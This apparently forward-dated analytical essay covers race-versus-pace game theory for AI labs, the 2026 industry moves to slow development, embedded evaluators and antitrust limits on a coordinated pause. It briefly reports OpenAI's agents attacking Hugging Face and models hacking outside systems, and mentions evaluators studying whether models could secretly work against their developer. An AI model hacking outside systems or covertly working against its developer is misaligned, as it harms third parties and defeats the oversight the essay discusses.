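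A company with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns a profit of e^(αA − βB). Here α measures how much the company's own progress raises its profit, and β measures how much its rival's progress lowers it. Since α is larger than β, both companies' profits grow if they advance together, at the rate α − β.

Racing means always developing AI at full speed. Pacing means that once both companies have reached the safety threshold, they advance their AI exactly as fast as the threshold rises. An equilibrium is a pair of plans that neither company would gain by abandoning on its own. Fudenberg and Koh find that the equilibria depend on the hazard, which is the yearly risk of disaster once AI is above the threshold. If the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is moderate, racing and pacing are both equilibria. If it is high, pacing is the only equilibrium.

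### A worked example

Suppose the companies discount future profits at 10% a year, joint progress at full speed raises profits by 4% a year, and safety improves at half of full speed. For simplicity, assume that both companies start at the threshold and that the hazard is the same however far AI is above it.

If both pace, their profits grow by 2% a year and the disaster never happens. Each company is then worth 1 / (0.10 − 0.02) = 12.5 times its current yearly profit. If both race, their profits grow by 4%, but the hazard reduces the value of future profits just as discounting does. With a hazard of 1% a year, each company is worth 1 / (0.10 − 0.04 + 0.01) = 14.3 times its current yearly profit, so they would rather race. With a hazard of 3%, each is worth only 11.1 times that profit if they race, so they would rather pace.

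The two are equal at a hazard of (1 − 0.5) × 0.04 = 0.02, or 2% a year. Pacing lowers the companies' growth by two percentage points, so they gain from it if it lowers the hazard by more than two percentage points.

Growth of 4% a year is very low for this industry. If joint progress raised profits by 40% a year, the companies would prefer pacing only when the hazard was above 20% a year. A company whose sales grow twelvefold in a year would slow down for profit alone only if it believed the danger was enormous. But the model includes only the companies' lost profits. Leaders who also cared about a disaster's harm to everyone else would slow down at a lower hazard.

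### Why both might race anyway

At a hazard of 3%, both companies prefer pacing. But pacing and racing are both equilibria, so their shared preference doesn't determine what they will do.

To see why, suppose α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, which keeps the difference at 0.04. When both companies slow to half speed, each loses five points of growth from its own progress but avoids three points of damage from its rival's, for a net loss of two. A company that slows alone still suffers all the damage from its rival's progress, so it loses five points. It would slow alone only if the hazard were above (1 − 0.5) × 0.10 = 0.05, or 5% a year.

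| Hazard per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.3 | 12.5 | Racing |
| 3% | 11.1 | 12.5 | Racing or pacing |
| 6% | 8.3 | 12.5 | Pacing |

Even when the hazard is above 5%, a company gains from slowing alone only if it is ahead. If two companies are level and one keeps racing, the racing company determines the danger for both. At a hazard of 3%, a company that permanently slowed to half speed while an equal rival kept racing would be worth 7.1, compared with 11.1 if it raced too.

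The penalty for trying can be much smaller than that. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, finds that the rival won't slow down, and starts racing again. The leader ends up only 1.5% worse off than if it had never tried.

Companies can support restraint by threatening to race again. Each paces as long as the other does, and races forever if the other stops pacing. Below a hazard of 5%, this threat is credible even though racing endangers the company that makes it, because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. With the threat in place, the two can pace permanently whenever both prefer that to racing. The threat is harsh, though, and in practice a company could mistake a rival's new product for a broken promise and start a race that neither wanted.

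This result is more hopeful than Gan's because developers can respond to what a rival does. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold, because developers cannot change their speed later and so cannot respond if another breaks its word.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic, concluding that greater danger does not stop a race already under way. Its players assume that the opponent will speed up whatever they do. A player who waits will be dominated if the opponent's AI works and destroyed if it doesn't, so waiting offers no safety. Fudenberg and Koh's model produces a similar result when two companies are level and one will never slow down. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether real rivals respond to each other's restraint.

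Rivals who do respond can still respond too late. Models above the safety threshold stay dangerous during a pause, and profits stop growing while the companies wait for safety to catch up. In the example with a hazard of 3%, companies that had raced past the threshold for 2.6 years would need to pause for another 2.6 years. Under the model's formulas, both companies would rather keep racing at that point.

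### Two countries and a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) examines whether two countries would stop developing superintelligence out of self-interest. (Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence.) In the paper's model, one country, the frontrunner, is ahead of the other, the laggard. Each either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, which carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if that country wins. A country that pauses can still win, so the model's "pause" is closer to slow and careful development.

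Winning safely is worth 1. Losing safely is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, when the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, when the winner takes everything. The perceived cost of losing control of the AI falls on both countries, and it can be greater than 1, meaning that a catastrophe would be worse than victory would be good. There are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Frontrunner | Laggard |
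|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses |
| Trust | Pauses if it expects the laggard to | Pauses if it expects the frontrunner to |
| Subversion | Pauses | Races |
| Preemption | Races | Races |

For two equally capable countries in a fairly predictable, winner-take-all race, the paper's formulas imply that both will race if they put the harm from losing control below 1.6. If they put it above 8.9, each will pause whatever the other does. Between those values is the Trust outcome, in which both would rather pause, but each will race if it expects the other to. This resembles the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

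Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 lowers these two thresholds to 0.8 and 5.9. Countries that expected to share the benefits of AI would therefore stop at a lower level of fear. In an opinion piece for The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha points out that American leaders have been talking as if the winner's advantage were at its maximum, which leaves the least room for an agreement. He quotes President Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead.

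Subversion can happen when one country has a clear lead. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both countries behaved alike. It then pauses whatever the laggard does if it puts the harm from losing control above about 1.4, while the laggard keeps racing unless it puts the harm above 3.6. The laggard has little chance of winning if it is careful, so it has less to lose by being reckless.

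Sinha argues that the frontrunner cannot end this situation by cutting off the laggard's chips, and that the laggard has to become more afraid of a catastrophe. The formulas support this, since a larger lead makes the laggard slightly less willing to pause. But a larger lead also makes the laggard's recklessness less dangerous, because the laggard is less likely to win. If the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, the laggard wins 38% of the time in this example, but only about 3% if the gap is two and a half times as large. So restricting chips could reduce the chance of a catastrophe even if it didn't lead to an agreement.

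Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024. Most of this evidence is two or three years old, and governments have not moved steadily in that direction since. In September 2026 Trump called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express.

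### What rivals can see

A company can respond only to what it knows about. In the main version of their model, Fudenberg and Koh let each company see the other's progress immediately. In another version, a company's new capabilities stay hidden until it releases them after a fixed delay. A company that secretly races during the delay gets a head start before its rival can react, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

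If safety improves at half of full speed, six months of hidden racing produces a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress. Google was about that far behind Anthropic in November 2026, so that much hidden racing would be enough to decide who is first.

When progress is hidden, companies may be unable to sustain pacing even if they prefer it. In the worked example, pacing is an equilibrium at a hazard of 3% as long as the delay is under about 4.8 years. At a hazard of 2.1%, where the companies only slightly prefer pacing, they can tolerate a delay of at most five months. Above 5%, they can sustain pacing however long the delay is.

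Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, such as METR, could shorten the delay by tracking a company's models before release. This would help only if the evaluator told the other companies enough to reassure them.

Their July paper, *Racing to Ruin*, suggests that slightly better monitoring could make an agreement harder to reach if the companies trust each other very little. In its model, a company that stops can never start again, its rival finds out after a random delay, and neither knows whether the other is the kind of company that would ever stop. One illustration, taking the model's unit of time as a year, assumes an extreme hazard, with a 63% chance of disaster in the first year. If each company thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other would stop, they can agree on a date and stop together as long as news of a stop takes more than 2.3 years on average to arrive.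 If news is somewhat faster, the agreement fails because each prefers to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Stopping becomes worthwhile again only when news takes less than about seven months on average.

Countries have similar problems. Sinha notes that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance. Later treaties limited missiles, which satellites can count. He writes that, from outside, a data centre where a model is training its successor looks exactly like one answering questions about recipes. This is a good reason not to rely on satellites, but inspectors inside the building could tell the difference. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the United States and China could begin by telling each other where their major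 data centres are and how capable their unreleased models are.

Monitoring can deter cheating without catching every violation. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to a pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other doesn't find out in time, and 1.0 if both race. If cheating has a 32% chance of being caught and leading both to race, its expected payoff is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5. With any higher chance of detection, the country does better by complying.

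The longer a pause lasts, the less time each side has to react if the other cheats. Gan considers a country six months behind the leader that initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas spreading from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower no longer gets those ideas and needs 12 months to catch up. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that cheated would need only 8.6 months to catch up after one year of pausing, and 5.7 after two. The countries therefore have to spend more on monitoring, and by month 19 it costs more than the pause is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to almost 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start.

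Gan made up the national payoffs, so these dates are not forecasts. The direction of his results is probably right, though, which is discouraging for the American companies, whose models are closer together. In his model, a follower with as many chips as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. But companies in one country have some advantages over rival governments, since the same courts can enforce their contracts and they can admit the same evaluators.

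### More rivals, newcomers and slower safety research

More companies make restraint harder mainly because each has to trust all the others. If a company is 90% sure that its only rival will keep its word, it may be willing to risk holding back. With four such rivals, if they decide independently, the chance that all of them comply is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. An agreement may still be possible with more companies. *Racing to Ruin* notes that its argument for why companies eventually stop applies to any number of them, but only if each can immediately see the others stop.

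A more serious problem is that neither model includes newcomers. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that is behind creates no danger until it reaches the front, so leaders could slow down for a while even if some followers refused to. But leaders moving at half speed would lose a four-month lead to a follower at full speed in eight months, or somewhat later if the follower depends on their ideas. An agreement between American companies would therefore give them only a limited time to bring in the Chinese ones. A slower industry would also be easier to join, since a newcomer would have less to catch up on.

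The safety threshold is a simplification. Nobody knows where it is, and two companies that wanted to stay below it could disagree about whether they had already passed it. The model also assumes that safety improves at the same rate whatever the companies do. If safety researchers need stronger AI models to study, pacing could slow their work. In the worked example, if safety improved at 0.3 of full speed instead of 0.5, the companies would prefer pacing only above a hazard of 2.8%, up from 2%.

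Greater danger might not encourage restraint if stopping doesn't remove it. In most of *Racing to Ruin*, the danger ends when the companies stop. But Fudenberg and Koh also consider a permanent danger that stays at the level set by the most advanced model. Companies then stop because the danger is growing fast, not because it is already large. Raising the danger by the same amount at every level of capability makes them race for longer, because they have less of a future to protect.

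### If one leader thinks the danger is small

Both main models, like the earlier ones, assume that the rivals agree about the danger. Suppose instead that two evenly matched companies have the profits in the worked example, but one thinks the hazard is 3% a year and the other thinks it is 1%. The sceptical company expects racing to be worth at least 14.3 whatever its rival does, and pacing to be worth 12.5, so it races. Its rival can't deter it by threatening to start racing again, because the sceptical company prefers a race.

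The worried company now has no commercial reason to slow down either, so it races too. Its rival will pass the safety threshold anyway, so slowing down would cost the worried company money without making it safer. When companies are evenly matched, the least worried one can determine how fast they all move.

The same thing happens with two equally capable countries. Roussel and colleagues leave the case where countries hold different beliefs for future work, but we can apply their thresholds to each country separately. If one country puts the harm from losing control at 5 and the other puts it at 1, the second races whatever the first does, and the first then races too. They might both have paused if both had put the harm at 5.

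The prospects for a slowdown are a little better if the sceptic is behind. A leader that estimates the hazard at above 5% gains by slowing down until the sceptic catches up, which makes that period safer for everyone. But the race resumes once the leader has lost its lead.

Evidence that convinced the sceptic would solve the problem, but a sceptic may not find any evidence convincing until something has gone badly wrong. A company could also pretend to think the danger is small to get better terms from its rivals for slowing down. Neither model includes this kind of bargaining.

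Companies might not need to agree about the danger if they gave up less by pacing. If safety improved at 0.8 of full speed instead of 0.5, even the company that puts the hazard at 1% would value pacing at 14.7 and racing at 14.3, so it would prefer to pace. It would still race if it expected its rival to, but the two companies would want the same thing. Faster safety research could therefore help companies agree to slow down, as well as making AI safer directly.

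## What came of the 2026 attempt to slow down together?

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked for the means to slow AI development. In September, Amodei said it was time to start, and most of his rivals publicly agreed. By early December, two companies had let in outside evaluators, six had signed a voluntary accord that set no limit on the pace of development, and Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

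### The employees' statement

More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They argued that society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody had the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

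The employees who signed the open letter were not yet asking anyone to slow down, so, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, people could sign without agreeing on how bad the danger was or whether it was time to act. Signing was also easy because it didn't commit the employees or their companies to do anything.

Amodei signed the statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies, though OpenAI said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Musk's company did not take part. According to a count Mowshowitz relays, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by 28 July, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

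The statement didn't specify the tools. Fist, Khan and colleagues suggested one design in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. The government would first define the point at which automated AI research became severely dangerous. If companies passed that point, the government would give them incentives to move resources out of the riskiest research and into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and Khan, who work at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, weren't sure that pacing would do more good than harm, partly because they feared clumsy regulation. They still thought it was worth preparing for, since the government would probably regulate even more clumsily if it waited for an emergency.

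John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, commented that he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved. In early August the government set up a security review of advanced models before release, but it was voluntary and its details were unclear, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026).

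### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei went further than the employees and wrote that developers had to slow down now. One reason he gave was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, an accident he thought every frontier developer should treat as its own.

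He still opposed a pause. He thought extra time would have been wasted in 2023, but that a year or two would be valuable now that models were strong enough to be worth studying. He wanted companies to take long enough to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had.

His plan had three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside assessors continuing, employee-like access. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report accidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.
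2. **Coordination among democratic countries.** Their developers agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Governments would have to help, because some of this is legally difficult.
3. **Coordination with authoritarian governments**, above all China's.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. Amodei promised the evaluators desks, badges, laptops and "permissions mostly comparable to what internal risk assessment teams have", according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

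According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. Banning a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Getting both countries to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He compared such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side with enough to deter the other.

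Anthropic could take only one step alone, and that step does not slow anything down. Amodei considered evaluators essential because they could verify promises to slow down, but in September neither he nor anyone else made such a promise.

### What the other leaders agreed to

Altman replied within hours. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote, and he called evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea, and we will do the same". He also said that OpenAI needn't wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News. But he didn't say how much OpenAI would slow down or when it would start.

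On the same day he told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because that would be "ill-advised" given the worries about safety. The decision may have eased one source of pressure. But by the end of the month OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also expect growth, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

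Musk wrote "Dario is right" and reshared his peer-review plan, but promised nothing. Sharma reported that Hassabis said the essay pointed towards the "right path forward" at a "critical moment" and connected it to the standards body he had proposed in July. Hassabis didn't promise embedded evaluators or a slower pace either.

Amodei was easy to agree with because he hadn't proposed a specific limit. If he had proposed, say, that no company train a new frontier model before March, we would have learned much more from the replies about who was willing to slow down.

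### Would slowing down hand China the lead?

President Trump, worried that America would lose its lead, rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, also rejected it, worried that America would make its lead permanent. The newspaper called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and "exclude China from the global AI governance system", according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

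These fears concern different parts of Amodei's plan. If American companies alone slowed down, China would catch up. But Amodei also wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, which would help America stay ahead.

He responds to Trump's worry by arguing that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little advantage and could make AI much safer. Alberto likewise thinks China is too far behind for pacing to endanger the American lead.

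If American developers went at half speed and Chinese ones didn't slow down, the Americans would lose a month of their lead for every extra month they gained for safety work. The most they could gain is therefore the lead they started with. Amodei says America is rarely more than six to 12 months ahead, and most estimates for open-weight models are three or four months. Amodei wants a year or two for safety work, but an American slowdown could provide a few months, or perhaps a year, before China caught up.

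Chip controls could lengthen that time. Amodei supports three bills to tighten them, and Fist and colleagues also want to extend America's lead to gain more time. But tighter controls give Chinese officials more reason to believe the Global Times, and Amodei's plan eventually needs those officials to agree.

The objection is therefore strong against a slowdown of several years by American companies alone, but weak against a six-week delay, which uses up at most six weeks of the lead.

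The US and Chinese governments have cooperated a little. In September, when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI accidents, which Amodei later welcomed. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway AI for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't affect how fast either country builds the next model.

### The White House accord

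On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The executives were Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

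Each company that trains frontier models agreed to four layers of control:

1. Controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking other people's systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
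4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories didn't agree on a common auditor or testing method. They also set no limit on speed, so Gan expects the race to go on as before. The signatories said it might make sense to turn the four layers into law later. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety.

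The accord's wording helps explain how both Amodei and Zuckerberg could sign it. It begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is almost exactly Zuckerberg's position. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

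The accord could still do some good. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that heard directly from the safety team might have stopped the executives. But each company chooses its own auditor, and the public may never find out if a board ignores its auditor.

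### Amodei's five principles

Amodei published his second essay on 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. This time he wanted laws, and wrote that nobody should trust big technology companies to regulate themselves completely. He proposed five principles:

- **Risk assessments.** A company would have to assess the risks before it trained a new frontier model or used one internally, as well as before releasing it. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, adds that companies would have to disclose serious accidents.
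- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models. The government could block a model's release or stop the company from using it internally.
- **Embedded evaluators** with employee-like access.
- **A speed limit** to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involved.
- **Pacing.** Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

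The speed limit is the most concrete proposal. It would bar a new frontier model from working on its successors for 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

To illustrate his point with invented numbers, suppose it takes 60 days to build a successor. A 90-day wait would make each generation take 150 days, which is a big delay but not a dramatic one. If AI became so good at research that it could build a successor in five days, there could be 73 generations in a year without the wait and about four with it. The rule would therefore slow development most in the runaway situation it is meant to prevent. However, older models could continue doing research during the wait, and somebody would have to decide which models are new enough for the rule to cover.

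Amodei also wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and let states go further, and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause carelessly. This seems to conflict with a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress and that later leaked. According to Mowshowitz, the bill would have overridden a good deal of state law, and he wasn't sure that passing it would be better than passing nothing.

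Critics attacked the second essay from both sides. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligent AI, said that slowing it down was not enough. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei had thought hard about how to control AI but had ignored how to control the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Mowshowitz supports the principles but thinks that a company such as xAI or Meta could easily write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed nothing. His objection seems the most practical of the three, since the first four principles all depend on somebody noticing when a company is deceiving them.

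Anthropic has started to follow a weaker version of its own proposals. A new model that advances the frontier can't work on future models for 14 days, except on safety research. In the example above, that wait would still allow 19 generations a year. The company also delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its security by then. It has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it gets better at detecting misuse.

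Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial", and it is a real concession in a close race. At the usual rate of progress, Epoch's index rises about 1.6 points in six weeks, a little under half of Anthropic's lead over Google in November. The halt on releases looks like a smaller concession for now, because Anthropic announced it three weeks after launching the best model on the market.

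### Who the evaluators are

Anthropic came close to keeping its promise. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, accidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly object to them, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, so the final terms seem to reflect hard bargaining.

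METR's team can't see Anthropic's customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. The architecture could matter for safety, for example if Anthropic built a model that did much of its thinking before producing any readable words. Anthropic fears leaks because METR also works with its competitors, but says it will generally try to share the architecture when the stakes justify it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The fear has some basis, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive.

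OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the terms:

| Evaluator | What it will examine at OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to publish what staff say |
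| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Covers only that run at first |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These are useful studies by capable people, but they are not what Altman promised. Mowshowitz points out that the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages on Slack and can talk only to some of its staff. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which was the first job on Amodei's list. OpenAI can also approve the members of some teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

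Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made the same complaint. One, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching auditors haggle with the company over small improvements in access. Altman had already promised employee-like access, so Balesni asked his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" All three may have a grudge, but the published terms support their complaint.

OpenAI calls this a first phase. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the company's announcement linked the assessments to the White House accord. The announcement did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord calls only for an outside evaluator to check the company's controls, so OpenAI can plausibly say it is complying. An unintended drawback of the accord may be that it gave companies an easier promise to keep.

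Google, Meta and xAI also signed the accord, so they have a duty to the public to use an outside evaluator, but none of them appears to have announced an embedded one.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR is funded by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from their employees, but it uses a large amount of free access to their models. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, so it could probably keep operating even if it annoyed Anthropic.

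The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece, objects that METR gets some funding from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR's list of supporters doesn't name Open Philanthropy, though the list is incomplete. Even without the money, a reviewer may find it awkward to condemn a friend's company, since many people in AI safety know one another well. So far, METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. It questioned the methods in the company's August risk report, though it agreed that the risk was low. But METR was already reviewing Anthropic's reports in 2025, so these reviews don't show what the embedded team adds.

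Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that must get approval before it publishes, and with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not depend on the company financially. Accenture could survive losing $200 million a year, but the loss would matter to the people who run the Anthropic account.

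The limits on what evaluators can share between companies are a larger gap than any of these. Fudenberg and Koh suggested that evaluators could help rivals slow down together by showing each of them what the others were doing. METR is well placed to do this because it now has staff inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI. But Anthropic treats details of its training and computing power as trade secrets, and keeps METR's embedded team separate even from other METR researchers who work with the company. OpenAI will learn little beyond what METR publishes. If Anthropic quietly sped up, its evaluators might know but be unable to tell OpenAI.

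### What the companies released meanwhile

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of that month. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Freedom Bunker reported that Logan Kilpatrick, a manager at Google, had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

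None of this broke a promise, because nobody had promised to stop, and it doesn't prove that the companies ignored what they had said. They had probably begun training most of these models before September, and a training run that Anthropic starts in January instead of November will affect its releases only later in 2027. OpenAI also lost a few weeks of research to its pauses. Still, the models on sale in early December showed no sign that the industry had agreed to slow down.

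Anthropic's public remarks have been inconsistent too. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, noted that it had said "you can't do safety from second place" after the White House accord. Amodei replied by listing costly decisions Anthropic had made for safety, such as delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. Both accounts appear accurate, and a company that believes it must stay first will slow down only a little.

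OpenAI did take one further step that could help with an agreement. It published data on how well its models have predicted text over time, which is the measure it has suggested for a cap on improvement. For now OpenAI is measuring its own models, so its competitors would have to trust its numbers.

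## Would an agreement to slow down be a cartel?

Amodei's plan needs rival companies to agree to limit how fast they improve their models. If cement makers agreed to produce less cement, prosecutors would call them a cartel, a group of competitors who act together to hold down output or keep up prices. Safety may be a better reason to hold back than any the cement makers have, but American courts are reluctant to consider such reasons. Critics also doubt that safety is the real reason, because a slower race could save the companies a lot of money.

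### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, since almost any contract restrains somebody. Whoever brings the case must first prove an agreement, which a court can infer from what competitors said and did, even if they signed nothing. But a company that decides on its own to slow down has made no agreement, so its decision is legal.

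Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices, are illegal in themselves, or "per se", however good the companies' motives were. If three bakeries share a delivery van, a judge will ask whether customers end up better or worse off, but will probably skip that question if the bakeries agree to bake fewer loaves. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that a court could put a coordinated pause in the same category as the agreement to bake fewer loaves.

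Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. The main precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics banned competitive bidding, so its members could not discuss prices until a customer had chosen an engineer. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would do worse work and endanger the public. The trial court saw no need to find out whether this was likely, and the Supreme Court upheld its decision, calling the society's argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

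Under the rule of reason, courts consider whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. An industry cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is bad, because Congress has already decided that question. Allowing this defense would also be impractical, since almost any cartel could claim that low prices lead to shoddy and dangerous work.

Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who had bought nothing. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, so AI differs mainly in the scale of the harm. A company's lawyers would not want to be the first to test the argument, because a defendant that loses must pay three times the damage it caused. Customers and state governments can also sue even if the federal government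 does not object.

### Warnings, standards and speed limits

Sharing information about threats carries the least legal risk. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, announced in 2014 that they were unlikely to object to companies sharing technical information about cyberattacks. A 2015 law exempted such exchanges from antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the 2014 policy covers information such as the signature of an attack, but not prices, customers or business plans. A warning about a jailbreak fits this description well, but a warning that an unreleased model is dangerously good at hacking fits less well because it also tells competitors about a future product.

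Information about distillation is harder to classify because the companies share it partly to protect their sales. When a reporter asked about this sharing in April 2026, Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said only that his staff monitored the issue, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

Shared safety standards are riskier, but courts would usually judge them by their effects. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) points to a law on joint research that guarantees qualifying projects this treatment and can limit damages to the actual loss. Joint testing of models could qualify.

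The main danger is that companies will write a standard to keep a competitor out. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable for something similar. An official on its boiler safety committee worked for the leading maker of a safety device. He and the committee's chairman arranged for the society to issue a letter about its safety code, and the company's salesmen used the letter to tell customers that a newcomer's device was unsafe. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could face the same charge if its rules suited only their own models.

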